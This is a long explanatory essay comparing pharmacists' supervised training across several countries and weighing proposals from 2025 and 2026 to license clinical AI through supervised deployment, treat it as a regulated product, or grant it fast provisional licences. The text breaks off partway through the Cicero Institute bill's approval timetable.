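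Koduah and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to run the schools, the regulator or the pharmacists' society, so it isn't surprising that the interviewees thought the change necessary. Two of their reasons are good. Pharmacists can work across West Africa more easily if neighbouring countries agree on how long training lasts, and students need more rotations if patients need more clinical advice. But a six-year bachelor's degree like Japan's could have provided both the common training length and the extra rotations.

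### Doctorates in Canada, Thailand, India and France

Canada's ten pharmacy schools replaced their bachelor's degrees with a PharmD one at a time over more than a decade, starting with the Université de Montréal in 2007. Kim and colleagues note that the Pharmacy Examining Board of Canada added a practical test, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), to its licensing examination in 2000, so most candidates had to demonstrate their skills to outside examiners well before the schools changed the degree.

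Thailand also moved to a six-year PharmD. Koduah and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison of several countries, attribute this to demand for pharmacists with better skills in clinical work and the drug industry. India's pharmacy council introduced a six-year PharmD in 2008 but kept the shorter diploma and bachelor's degree as routes to registration. Pharmacists with a PharmD therefore start with the same registration as those with a diploma, despite having more training.

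France has an older national doctorate, which students earn by writing a thesis. Two ministries organise the training, and much of it is the same nationwide. *Pharmacy Education and Clinical Pharmacy Training in France* (Ranchon, Chanoine et al., 2024) describes how reformers added supervised practice in stages. A 1978 reform introduced six weeks in a hospital, and a 1985 reform replaced this with a full year at half-time. Every student now does this in the fifth year, after passing a national certificate examination based on case studies.

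In the sixth year, students who want to work in community pharmacies spend six months full-time in one, while those who want to work in industry spend the six months in a company. Both groups receive the same doctorate, so even within one country the title does not show how much time its holder has spent with patients.

### A supervised year after the degree

In Britain and Australia, students complete a four-year degree and then about 12 months of supervised work before a licensing examination, according to *Preparing competent graduates for delivering pharmaceutical care* (Abdi, Meštrović and colleagues, 2019). The British degree is a master's. During the 52 weeks of training that follow it, a tutor continually assesses the trainee against set standards, including standards for dealing with people, according to Kim and colleagues.

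Putting the training year after the degree changes who is responsible for it. An American student on rotation is still her school's responsibility, whereas a British trainee has graduated and is normally a paid employee. This makes the year much cheaper for the trainee, but her employer has an incentive to use her as extra staff.

In 2021 the General Pharmaceutical Council, the regulator for England, Scotland and Wales, set new training standards so that pharmacists could prescribe from the day they register, starting in 2026. Neither the degree nor the training year got longer. Pharmacists who registered under the old standards can keep practising, but they need a separate course to prescribe. The PharmD, by contrast, gave new American pharmacists no extra powers.

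The table compares the main routes. The details for South Korea are from 2017 and those for Ghana from 2020.

| | Years of study | Supervised practice | Tests before and after it | Doctorate required? | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 6 | 1,740 hours, during the degree | Before: the school's own tests. After: national and law examinations | Yes | 2000, for new students |
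| Japan | 6 | 22 weeks, during the degree | Before: shared computer-based test and OSCE. After: national examination | No, bachelor's | 2006 |
| South Korea | 6 | 35 weeks (1,400 hours), during the degree | After: multiple-choice national examination | No | 2009 |
| Ghana | 6 for the PharmD | 480 introductory hours, plus final-year rotations | After: licensing examination | No | 2012 |
| France | At least 6 | A half-time hospital year, then 6 months in a pharmacy or company | Before the hospital year: certificate examination. After: thesis | Yes | 1985, for the hospital year |
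| Britain | 4 | 52 weeks, after the degree | During: tutor's assessments. After: licensing examination | No, master's | 2026, for prescribing |
| Australia | 4 | 12 months, after the degree | After: licensing examination | No | Long-standing |

### Separating the title from the practice

China has some of the longest rotations, in a bachelor's degree. In 2018, its education ministry set a national standard for five-year clinical pharmacy degrees that requires a final internship of at least 42 weeks, including 30 of clinical work and 12 in a pharmacy department. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical pharmacy undergraduate education in China*, checked the published programmes of ten universities and found that all met the minimum and two required 52 weeks. The standard covers teaching in only one specialised degree, which 52 institutions offered in 2019, and most Chinese pharmacy students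 take a different course. But it shows that a university can require more weeks of advanced practice than ACPE does without awarding a doctorate.

Malta offers a PharmD but doesn't require one for a licence. Pharmacists there need a four-year bachelor's degree and then a three-semester master's. Since 2014 the University of Malta has offered a three-year PharmD with the University of Illinois at Chicago, but only to people already licensed to practise. Pham, Azzopardi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Student Perspectives on a Collaborative International Doctorate of Pharmacy Program* that the degree ranks alongside a PhD and includes a research dissertation, which American PharmD students don't have to write. Most of the students they surveyed had enrolled to improve their knowledge, and about a third mentioned better job prospects.

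Most of these reforms added classes and supervised practice at the same time, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the practice. Japan's pharmacy students got two more years of university along with their 22 weeks of supervised practice, and any improvement in their work could have come from either.

Turkey came closer to changing only the supervised practice. In 2005 it extended its degree from four years to five, with a traineeship of at least six months, and it later added a compulsory year in a community pharmacy after graduation. Abdi and colleagues doubt that the pharmacists supervising such trainees always had the clinical knowledge to teach them, since many had trained under the old system. At the university hospital in Northern Cyprus where Abdi and colleagues ran their own course, preceptors had to provide and document clinical services on the wards for 60 days before they could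 take students. The extra year could have been a useful experiment, but according to Abdi and colleagues, Turkey introduced it without assessing what it would add to the five-year degree.

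## The case for licensing clinical AI after a supervised period

The American proposals of 2025 and 2026 to license clinical AI draw mostly on the training of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but Ruth would recognise nearly every step from pharmacy. The AI would pass an examination, work under supervision with real patients, and then get a licence that a regulator could suspend if the AI did badly. In Britain, a national commission has recommended a similar supervised stage without calling the result a licence.

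### Mistakes that a test before launch will miss

Bressman and colleagues started the current debate in November 2025. They argue against using the FDA's device rules for general models, partly because these models have a broad range of uses. The rules also work best when one manufacturer makes the whole product. With a general model, one company may build the underlying system, a second may adjust it for medical use and a third may add plug-ins. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, notes in its summary of the proposal that this leaves no one clearly accountable to a regulator.

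General models also make different mistakes from narrow tools. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), compares these mistakes to human gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. A model might lack the information that a new drug interacts with blood thinners, or it might have that information and still renew the prescription of a patient who has just mentioned nosebleeds. An examination can find the gap in knowledge fairly easily, but the lapse of judgement, like a student's, is more likely to show up with real patients.

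Bakul Patel, who directs digital health strategy and regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a related argument in March 2026. They think nobody could test every possible interaction with a generative AI tool before approving it, and that a test before approval would miss some of what the tool does afterwards (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). No examiner can test a doctor on every patient she will meet either, so the profession samples her knowledge, watches her work for several years and keeps checking on her after that.

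This argument has two premises, neither of which requires AI to think like a doctor. The first, that a general system will meet cases nobody tested, is close to certain. The second, that supervised work with patients exposes faults that tests on stored cases miss, is plausible, but only if the reviewers notice the faults.

Supporters can also point to how little review clinical AI gets now. According to Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose models in clinical use probably meet the definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated. If so, a licence would replace very little existing oversight, so the usual complaint that a new scheme weakens an old safeguard doesn't apply.

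### A licence with a list of permitted tasks

Under the Bressman proposal, the developer applies for a licence for its base model, the general system on which it and others build products (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*). The model must first reach a minimum score in each area of competence, on tests that Bressman and colleagues liken to national board examinations. It then does a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system with expertise in AI.

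The licence specifies which functions the AI may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy in each. This resembles pharmacy's entrustable professional activities. For example, the same model might sort X-rays with little supervision while a clinician checks every drug it recommends. This approach is more cautious than a pharmacist's licence, which lets a new pharmacist do the whole job from the first day.

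Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow on its wards, and could switch the AI off if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the developer would rerun updated tests and report how the AI had performed with patients. A "digital board" would hear complaints and could put the AI on probation, order a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of the models it had disciplined.

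Bressman and colleagues wrote with the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 in mind, a bill before Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. They thought that independent practice "may still be a stretch", and were at least as concerned with models that already help clinicians diagnose and treat patients.

### An AI for a clinic that has lost its doctors

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel took the idea further in April 2026 with a scheme specifically for autonomous systems. In the opening of their article, reproduced in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they treat the shortage of doctors and the regulation of AI as one problem. They argue that the shortage creates urgent demand for autonomous AI, but that such systems need a different kind of regulation because they adapt and because so many clinical decisions are risky.

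In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes two ways AI could relieve the shortage. It can help existing clinicians see more patients, which he agrees is useful, but the number of clinicians limits the gain and the extra work may burn them out. Or it can handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision, which he calls the only path that actually expands capacity. That is a bit strong, since a distant doctor with good software could also cover more patients by video. But he is right that a tool that helps each doctor see a fifth more patients would not help a clinic with no doctor.

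His example is a clinic of that sort, a federally supported health centre in a rural area that has lost most or all of its physicians. Patients there may wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. Suppose the clinic wants an AI to provide primary care. It would go through these steps:

1. **Examinations.** The AI sits all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the test that doctors take for a licence, and any relevant specialty examinations. It has to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers.
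2. **Supervised deployment.** The AI starts seeing patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases. It has to perform adequately over a set number of patients.
3. **A limited licence.** The AI may now work within a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. **Renewal.** The licence expires after one or two years unless the regulator renews it, and monitoring continues throughout.

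The examination standard is higher for AI than for people. About half of recent human test-takers score below the median, and many of them still become doctors, just as Ruth has to pass the NAPLEX but doesn't have to beat the typical candidate. But the examination will probably stop few serious products, because leading language models already do very well on questions of this type. Licensing would therefore depend mostly on the supervised period.

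Bergman measures the supervised period in patients, whereas ACPE measures rotations in hours. Patients are the better unit for software because it might handle hundreds in a week at a busy clinic but none for days at a quiet one. Deciding how many patients would be enough is difficult.

The reviewers are a more immediate problem for this clinic. It has few or no doctors on site, so it would need to find remote reviewers or rely on its remaining nurse practitioners, and it couldn't start the supervised period without them. Reviewing would also use some of the clinical time that the AI is meant to save, which may be worthwhile if the period is short and the licence lasts.

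Once the AI is licensed, how much patients benefit depends on their condition. A farmer who hurt his back lifting hay books an online visit. The AI takes a full history, finds no warning signs, and recommends exercises and an over-the-counter painkiller, all within half an hour. The next patient probably has a bladder infection and needs an antibiotic. The AI can recommend one, but she has to wait for a clinician to prescribe it. A third patient mentions chest pain, and the AI immediately hands the case to a human. To complete the second patient's visit on its own, the AI would need a licence that covered antibiotics, presumably after reviewers had checked its work on more patients like her.

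Bergman also wants any institution that deploys clinical AI to have a proper oversight function that covers buying, testing, monitoring and retiring it. It would have to arrange for the AI to escalate urgent cases and for staff to report harm. He considers it essential to test the AI on the clinic's own patients, because good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee good results locally. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients will develop a dangerous reaction to infection. A large hospital could do all this, but a clinic that can't keep a doctor may struggle to hire someone to audit software, so it would probably need a larger health system to do the work for it.

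### A federal office to issue the licences

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. Fees from developers would fund it, as such fees help fund the FDA. The office would consult with developers before they applied, so they would know what evidence to collect. It would draw on the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical residencies, and on the medical specialty boards, to set the standards.

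The federal office's certificates would bind every state. This is the main reason for wanting a statute, because an executive order can't override state law on its own, as Bergman notes. States are already considering more than 250 bills that affect AI, according to Penn LDI, and Utah has begun pilots under its own rules. Bergman would have states leave competence testing to the federal office and focus on matters such as scope of practice, enforcement and insurance coverage. Bressman is more willing to work with state experiments in the meantime, provided states agree on standards and don't let developers set the terms.

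### L-plates in Britain

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare compared its proposal to the rules for British learner drivers, who display a red letter L on the car and must have a qualified driver beside them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, had set up the commission a year earlier under two practising doctors.

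The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would first work under close supervision and tight guardrails, then get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and performed well in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage could take place at healthcare providers that demonstrate enough "AI readiness". These providers would apply extra risk controls and collect the evidence for full authorisation.

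The commission's reasoning resembles Patel and Blumenthal's. It found that current rules suit products that change little and that a regulator can assess once, whereas AI products change quickly and perform differently from place to place. It therefore also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's use, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

An AI that finishes its supervised stage in Britain could be given fuller authorisation and still need a clinician's approval for every prescription. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided there was meaningful human oversight. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants treated that oversight as critical and accuracy as the top priority. The two doctors who wrote the foreword add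 that patients, carers and the public also consistently stressed human connection.

Britain is also further along. The American schemes are proposals in medical journals, and Bergman's would need an act of Congress. The British government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it still has to put them into practice.

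### Where the proposals part

| Proposal | Who gives permission | What the permission covers | Who supervises first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Ideally a new federal digital board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A base model, for listed functions and patients | Accredited health systems with AI expertise |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new office in the federal health department | An AI model, for a defined scope in a particular setting | Clinicians who review its cases at the clinic |
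| Patel and Blumenthal | The FDA or a public-private national board | A generative AI tool | Expert clinicians, as in a residency |
| The British commission | The MHRA | A new AI model, as a medical device | Healthcare providers that can show AI readiness |

If a licence covers a base model rather than its use in one setting, a developer could complete one residency at a university hospital and then sell to clinics across the country. That keeps costs down, but a rural clinic's patients may be older, poorer and further from an emergency department than the ones the reviewers saw. Bressman and colleagues rely on each institution's AI committee to catch the difference, but a rural clinic probably doesn't have one.

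Bergman's scheme tests the AI on the patients it will treat. He criticises a 2026 White House order on powerful AI models for reviewing the model, when "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning where and how people use it. The same criticism applies to a licence for a base model. But if every clinic counted as a new setting, a company with 500 customers would need 500 supervised periods. A sensible compromise would be one long period at an expert centre, followed by a short local one wherever the patients or the work are very different.

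Patel and Blumenthal are the least specific about their plan's legal force. They call it "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", although their proposed national board could withdraw a tool's certificate. If a hospital could lawfully keep using the tool without a certificate, the certificate would be much weaker than a licence. Patel's employer develops generative AI, so it has an interest in whether a legislature chooses certificates or licences.

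The British plan keeps AI under device law, with the existing regulator in charge. A country can therefore adopt a supervised period without deciding that software is a kind of practitioner.

### Liability and expertise

Rittenberg and colleagues welcome the Bressman proposal as a "clever thought experiment" but think it leaves important details open, including whether licensing could replace central regulation. Someone has to look for a model's particular dangers before it is used with any patient, and a residency starts too late for that. Bressman and colleagues largely agree. They would let the FDA keep assessing models before launch, which would also spare developers from applying to 50 states.

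Liability is harder to assign for an AI than for a student. When a supervised student in Utah harms a patient, the preceptor is responsible for the student's actions. Rittenberg and colleagues ask who would take responsibility for an AI's decisions and pay for its errors. Bressman and colleagues propose that liability depend on the AI's autonomy and the risk of its work. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the AI has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function. Liability would move to the developer as the AI gains autonomy, for example in low-risk work.

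Shifting liability from the reviewer to the developer once the AI is autonomous gives developers a good reason not to seek autonomy before the AI is ready, but it leaves two problems. During the supervised period, the reviewer carries the risk for a product she didn't make, and she may want to be paid for that or refuse the work. After that period, the developer could be the company that built the base model, the one that adapted it or the one that wrote a plug-in, and all three may blame each other.

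The British commission would deal with part of this through contracts in which manufacturers and healthcare providers set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff aren't left with all of the responsibility once the AI is in use. It also wants the health department to work out how patients can get redress. When its members discussed early access in March 2026, they said that manufacturers must still be able to show that their systems are safe and improve patients' outcomes, and they wanted a fast way to settle disputes so that long court cases didn't interrupt access (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

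Rittenberg and colleagues also doubt whether a licensing body could acquire the expertise. Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but judging whether a software patch has fixed a fault takes a different skill. Bergman's office is the better reply to this doubt, because developers' fees could pay for engineers that 50 state boards could never afford individually. But most of the bodies he would consult on standards are experts in training doctors and inspecting hospitals, so the office would have to build much of its technical knowledge from scratch.

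Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, sees the Patel and Blumenthal proposal as an important shift in thinking. But Craven quotes her as saying that clinicians are already "burnt-out and stretched thin", and that they can't realistically audit every output of an AI system in the long run. Her concern partly supports the case for a licence, because a supervised period would require that effort only for a limited time, while a rule that a clinician must approve every case would require it permanently.

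## The case for licensing only people and testing AI as a product

The main American doctors' associations would accept a permanent duty to review AI's work, because they want someone who could lose their licence to be responsible for every decision about a patient. They would have regulators test clinical AI as a product, as they do with scanners, and leave clinicians responsible for using it. The American Medical Association (AMA) announced a new policy in November 2026 under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

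### Why a licence needs somebody to discipline

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A licence is a bargain. Utah lets Ruth dispense drugs, which it forbids most people to do, and in return she owes duties to her patients and answers to the state for her conduct.
2. The bargain has force because the state can punish her. If she loses her licence, she loses her career.
3. A program has no career. A board could suspend it, but the program would not regret its mistake or dread the next hearing.
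4. The duties must therefore rest with people or companies, and a licence in the program's name makes it harder for an injured patient to tell which.
5. So the state should license only people, test programs as products, and make a licensed clinician answer for what they do.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made much of this case in a July letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. Public Citizen and ten co-signing organisations wrote, "No AI system assumes professional ethical duties." They also objected to marketing terms such as "AI doctor", which may lead patients to think that software owes them the same duties as a doctor.

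The first three steps are right, though plenty of pharmacists would be careful without the threat. The fourth is weaker. States license pharmacies as well as pharmacists, so a licence holder need not be a person. Under the Bressman proposal the developer applies for the AI's licence, and a regulator could put the licence in the developer's name. A suspension would then cost the company revenue. Ruth would still have more to lose, because she can't start over as a different pharmacist, whereas a company can retire a suspended program and sell a new one the next year.

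The fifth step's demand for a clinician doesn't follow from the other four steps if it means that a clinician must approve every decision. An implanted defibrillator has no medical licence, but it detects dangerous heart rhythms and delivers shocks without anyone's approval. A cardiologist chooses it for the patient and follows her up. So a country can refuse to license machines and still let some of them act alone. Whether a program that renews prescriptions should be one of them depends on how safe it is, not on what the word "licence" means.

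Public Citizen also says AI prescribing may already amount to practising medicine without authority. If it does, the current pilots may be unlawful, but a legislature could change the law.

### What the AMA asked for in 2026

In June the American Medical Association's delegates decided that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). They told the association's leaders to campaign for laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician" (*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026).

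The delegates also had practical worries. *美國醫學會推醫療AI新政 確保醫師主導而非取代專業* (康, 2026) describes a case in which an AI reading a laboratory report mistook the patient's haemoglobin for her HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Read as an HbA1c, an unremarkable haemoglobin of 13 would indicate badly uncontrolled diabetes. The delegates also called for a study of the licensing questions that autonomous AI raises.

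In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Under the framework, such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This position is more open than June's, since an AI system might one day have enough evidence to gain that authority. The November policy on licences is compatible with this position, provided the AI gets its authority as a product and not as a physician.

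The AMA wants the FDA to match its oversight of generative AI to the risk, so that it protects patients while "supporting responsible medical device innovation". *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's standing policies, under which regulators should judge that risk by how automated the system is, how good the evidence is, and where people will use it. They should also consider reasonably foreseeable uses as well as those the maker intends. This would close a gap, since review now depends heavily on the maker's own claims.

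The standing policies require, "with few exceptions", a "qualified human" who can override the AI. That person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, and should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater.

On liability, the AMA has published a framework for clinical AI that calls for clear accountability. Its standing policies set out who should pay:

- Developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for harm that comes directly from a system failure or a misdiagnosis, and should carry insurance.
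- An organisation that orders clinicians to use an AI is liable if the order stops them from preventing harm.
- A party that enforces a gag clause about an AI's flaws takes on liability for any harm.
- Doctors are not liable for an AI's performance if they had no reason to suspect a problem with its quality or safety.

These rules mostly put the cost of harm on whoever could have prevented it, but doctors could carry more of the risk under the arrangement their own association prefers, in which a doctor reviews the program's recommendations. If the blood-pressure program autonomously renews a drug for a patient whose kidney test is a year overdue, the developer pays for any harm. If the program only recommends the renewal and a doctor approves it without noticing the overdue test, the patient's lawyer will probably accuse the doctor of a careless review.

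### Liability and recall without a licence

Product law can do most of what a licence does. FDA review can keep a bad program off the market, a lawsuit can compensate an injured patient, and a recall can take a dangerous program out of use. A recall might work better than professional discipline, since a company can switch off every copy of a program in an afternoon, while a pharmacy board has to investigate pharmacists one at a time.

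Testing AI as a product would require the FDA to start treating general-purpose models as medical devices. That would be a large change, as would licensing AI. Public Citizen wants medical boards to coordinate with federal regulators on this, and cites legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems probably count as devices.

Lawsuits have worse gaps. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that malpractice law was already falling behind the use of AI. Public Citizen points to concerns that some vendors write broad protections into their contracts and that patients struggle to get the records that would show what happened. Some injuries are too slow or too small for anyone to sue over. A woman may never find out that a program kept renewing too weak a dose, leaving her blood pressure slightly high for two years.

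Public Citizen sensibly proposes that somebody record, each time AI takes part in a patient's care, the information it used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. An investigator could then look for a pattern of weak doses without waiting for a patient to complain.

Accountability seems to require a company that the patient can identify, money to compensate her, records, and a regulator able to stop the program. The FDA could make most of these a condition of approval, or a licensing office could make them a condition of a licence. Congress might find it easier to write them all into a new licensing law than to stretch device law to cover them. That is a practical argument for Bergman's office, but it doesn't show that accountability requires a licence.

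### A supervised stage called a trial

The clearest statement of what evidence the product view would require came in response to Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, in which AI decides on prescription renewals. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and students, asked the state's medical licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair.

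The college wants researchers to evaluate the AI in varied clinical settings, with patients like those it will serve, before anyone lets it decide alone. They would count the problems it misses and the drugs it wrongly approves or refuses, and check for worse results among groups that already get poor care. Monitoring would continue afterwards. Although the college doesn't use the term, its proposal is in most respects a supervised deployment period.

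But the college sets a stricter standard of proof than the licensing proposals do. It argues that a high agreement rate does not by itself show that an AI is safe. If reviewers would approve 990 out of 1,000 renewals, a program that approves everything would agree with them 99% of the time and miss all ten patients who needed something else. A proper trial would compare outcomes for patients whose renewals came from the AI with outcomes for similar patients whose renewals came from doctors.

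The college treats the renewals that Utah's reviewers rejected, or wanted more information about, as a warning against moving too fast. These cases justify keeping the reviewers for now. But a supervised stage is meant to find such cases, and a pilot whose reviewers never rejected anything would be at least as worrying.

A harder problem is that nobody can fully test autonomous renewals without allowing some. If a doctor approves every decision first, the trial measures the AI and the doctor together. Running the program without acting on its decisions would reveal many of its mistakes, but not how patients behave when no doctor is involved. A trial would eventually have to let the program renew prescriptions for consenting patients, perhaps with a doctor reviewing each renewal within hours afterward. The college objects to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review", so it isn't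 clear whether it would accept such a trial, even though its own standard seems to require one.

Current device law wouldn't guarantee a trial either. People who want to test AI as a product need to say which route to market it should take, because 510(k) clearance could easily require less evidence than a licence would.

### Where these groups disagree

Public Citizen wants states to suspend the current prescribing pilots and halt future ones while regulators decide whether they are lawful and safe. Utah's medical licensing board had already called for suspending the Doctronic pilot. The American College of Physicians asked the board only to resist the move to autonomy, and praised the state's willingness to experiment.

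They also differ on whether AI could ever act alone. Public Citizen wants a licensed clinician to meaningfully review the circumstances of every patient for whom AI prescribes, diagnoses or recommends treatment. The college's "unless and until" leaves autonomy possible, but only with "appropriate physician oversight", which could mean anything from approving each renewal to auditing a sample. The AMA's standing policies allow a few exceptions. They also assign liability for autonomous systems, which implies that some will exist.

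The Federation of State Medical Boards' position is hard to place on either side. In December 2026 it called for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and for holding that AI to doctor-level standards (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations will matter only where state boards adopt them. But requiring a program to meet a doctor's standards before it does a doctor's work is much like requiring it to have a licence.

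Some doctors expected this. In March, Roxanne Tyroch asked the AMA's section for private practice physicians to back model legislation that would stop the federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Her proposal was not AMA policy, but it shows that some people who want to keep licences for humans don't trust the licensing boards to do so.

### Whether doctors are protecting their jobs

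Doctors have an obvious interest in a rule that a doctor must supervise AI, since it guarantees them work. The AMA's definition of a "qualified human" makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that this interest shaped its position. The definition excludes nurse practitioners, who may be the only clinicians left in a rural clinic. It also excludes Ruth from supervising an AI that renews prescriptions, even though she will have spent at least four years studying drugs.

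Doctors can't answer the charge of self-interest by saying they are not hostile to AI, because a self-interested profession would want a tool that takes over the paperwork and leaves the doctor in charge. More than 80% of doctors use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and 70% see it as a way to automate work that contributes to burnout, according to *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026).

A better answer is that people with no medical income to protect want much the same thing. The National Health Care for the Homeless Council and Social Security Works signed Public Citizen's letter, though so did a union with healthcare members and an organisation of doctors. The AMA similarly opposes letting health insurers replace a physician's review with AI when deciding whether to cover treatment, and wants insurers to disclose why they refuse coverage. Patients have as much reason as doctors to want that.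 Developers also have a financial interest in the opposite outcome, so motives alone can't decide the matter.

Requiring independent evidence, preserved records and insured developers would protect patients whether or not doctors gained from it. But requiring the reviewer to be a physician needs evidence that physicians catch more of the AI's mistakes than pharmacists or nurse practitioners do, and none of the groups making these demands offers any in its letters and policies.

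Physician supervision can also fail, as Public Citizen acknowledges, because managers in a busy clinic may press doctors to approve AI recommendations so quickly that the review becomes a formality. Public Citizen wants boards to require documentation of when clinicians intervene or override the AI. These records would show which doctors approve everything, although a doctor might do so because the AI's recommendations are very good. Pennic reports that 88% of doctors worry about losing skills to AI, and doctors who lose those skills would supervise it poorly even if they had enough time.

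The hardest cases are in places without enough doctors. 康 reports a fear that health systems will deploy AI disproportionately in poorer areas, giving vulnerable patients an algorithm instead of the physician other patients see. That would be unfair, and licensing the AI might make it look acceptable. But requiring a physician to approve prescription renewals does not add physicians, and a patient who waits weeks for an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets.

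## The case for fast provisional licences and early autonomy

Some people want AI to practise early because patients are already going without care. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the data company Palantir, has written a model bill for state legislatures on this basis. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) describes shortages and long waits as "present harms, not hypothetical ones". Under the bill, a company could treat patients on a time-limited provisional licence while the state measured its results. The licence would become full if those results met a set standard.

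### What the patient would get otherwise

An unproven AI is risky for someone with a good doctor, but someone whose local clinic has closed may otherwise have only a chatbot or no treatment at all. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, according to OpenAI's own reports, cited in slides that CHCANYS (2026), New York State's association of community health centres, put online. Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal pilot, also offers the public an "AI doctor" that suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers people to a human, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

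A prescription renewal generally needs a prescriber's authorisation, which pharmacists typically can't give (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). A pharmacist could have the tablets on the shelf and still have to send a patient back to a doctor who has no appointments available. An AI that renews prescriptions would help that patient, but so would a law that let pharmacists renew them.

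Cicero gives no figures for the shortages or the waits. More importantly, its bill would let companies treat everyone, but its argument applies only to patients without a doctor.

### Which AI would need a licence

The bill creates a new class of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The provider is the company that runs the AI. Version 2.0, from August 2026, decides who needs a licence by what the AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is:

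| What the AI does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical condition | Critical or time-sensitive condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment | No licence | No licence | Licence, if people rely on it in place of a clinician's judgement |
| Acts under a clinician who can intervene | Licence only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence | Licence |
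| Acts alone | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The second row weakens Cicero's complaint about unregulated consumer apps, because a chatbot that tells a man with back pain what he probably has and what to take would still need no licence. The bill might draw some people away from chatbots, because a licensed AI could prescribe any drug except controlled substances, and insurers couldn't refuse to pay just because the provider was an AI.

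### The provisional licence

A company's first licence lasts at least two years, and its AI has to meet published benchmarks to get it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports the same two years in version 2.1, which Cicero posted on 25 September. During the first licence, the company works in a "sandbox", where the state allows a new service under special rules and watches the results. The director of the state's licensing division may confine the AI to underserved counties, cap its number of patients, limit it to certain medical conditions or have a physician review a set number of cases.

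The bill requires none of these limits, so a supervised deployment period is optional and a company could start its provisional licence with full autonomy. The two years are not a minimum either, because a company can apply for early conversion once it has "clearly demonstrated" that it meets the benchmarks. Early conversion is sensible for software that handles many patients quickly, but the bill sets no minimum number of patients.

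Limits on location and patient numbers also have a large exception. Patients can use the AI outside these limits if they consent and a physician attests that they have a high need, for reasons such as a terminal illness, several chronic conditions or no timely access to a clinician. Some of these patients have the most to gain, but a wrong prescription could also do them the most harm. The exception would do little for patients who can't find a doctor, since a doctor must sign the attestation.

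To convert the licence, the director must find that the AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty. This resembles the standard in malpractice law, where a jury asks what a careful doctor would have done for one patient, but a regulator needs a number, such as how often careful doctors miss a dangerous drug interaction. Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects autonomous AI and wants health systems to prepare for it, says of doctors' missed diagnoses, "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high" (Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm.

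### If the state misses its deadline

The bill gives officials a strict timetable:

1. They have 30 days to tell the company what is missing from its application. If they don't, the application counts as complete.
2. They then have 90 days to grant or refuse the licence, or 120 if an ethics board needs to review the company's research.
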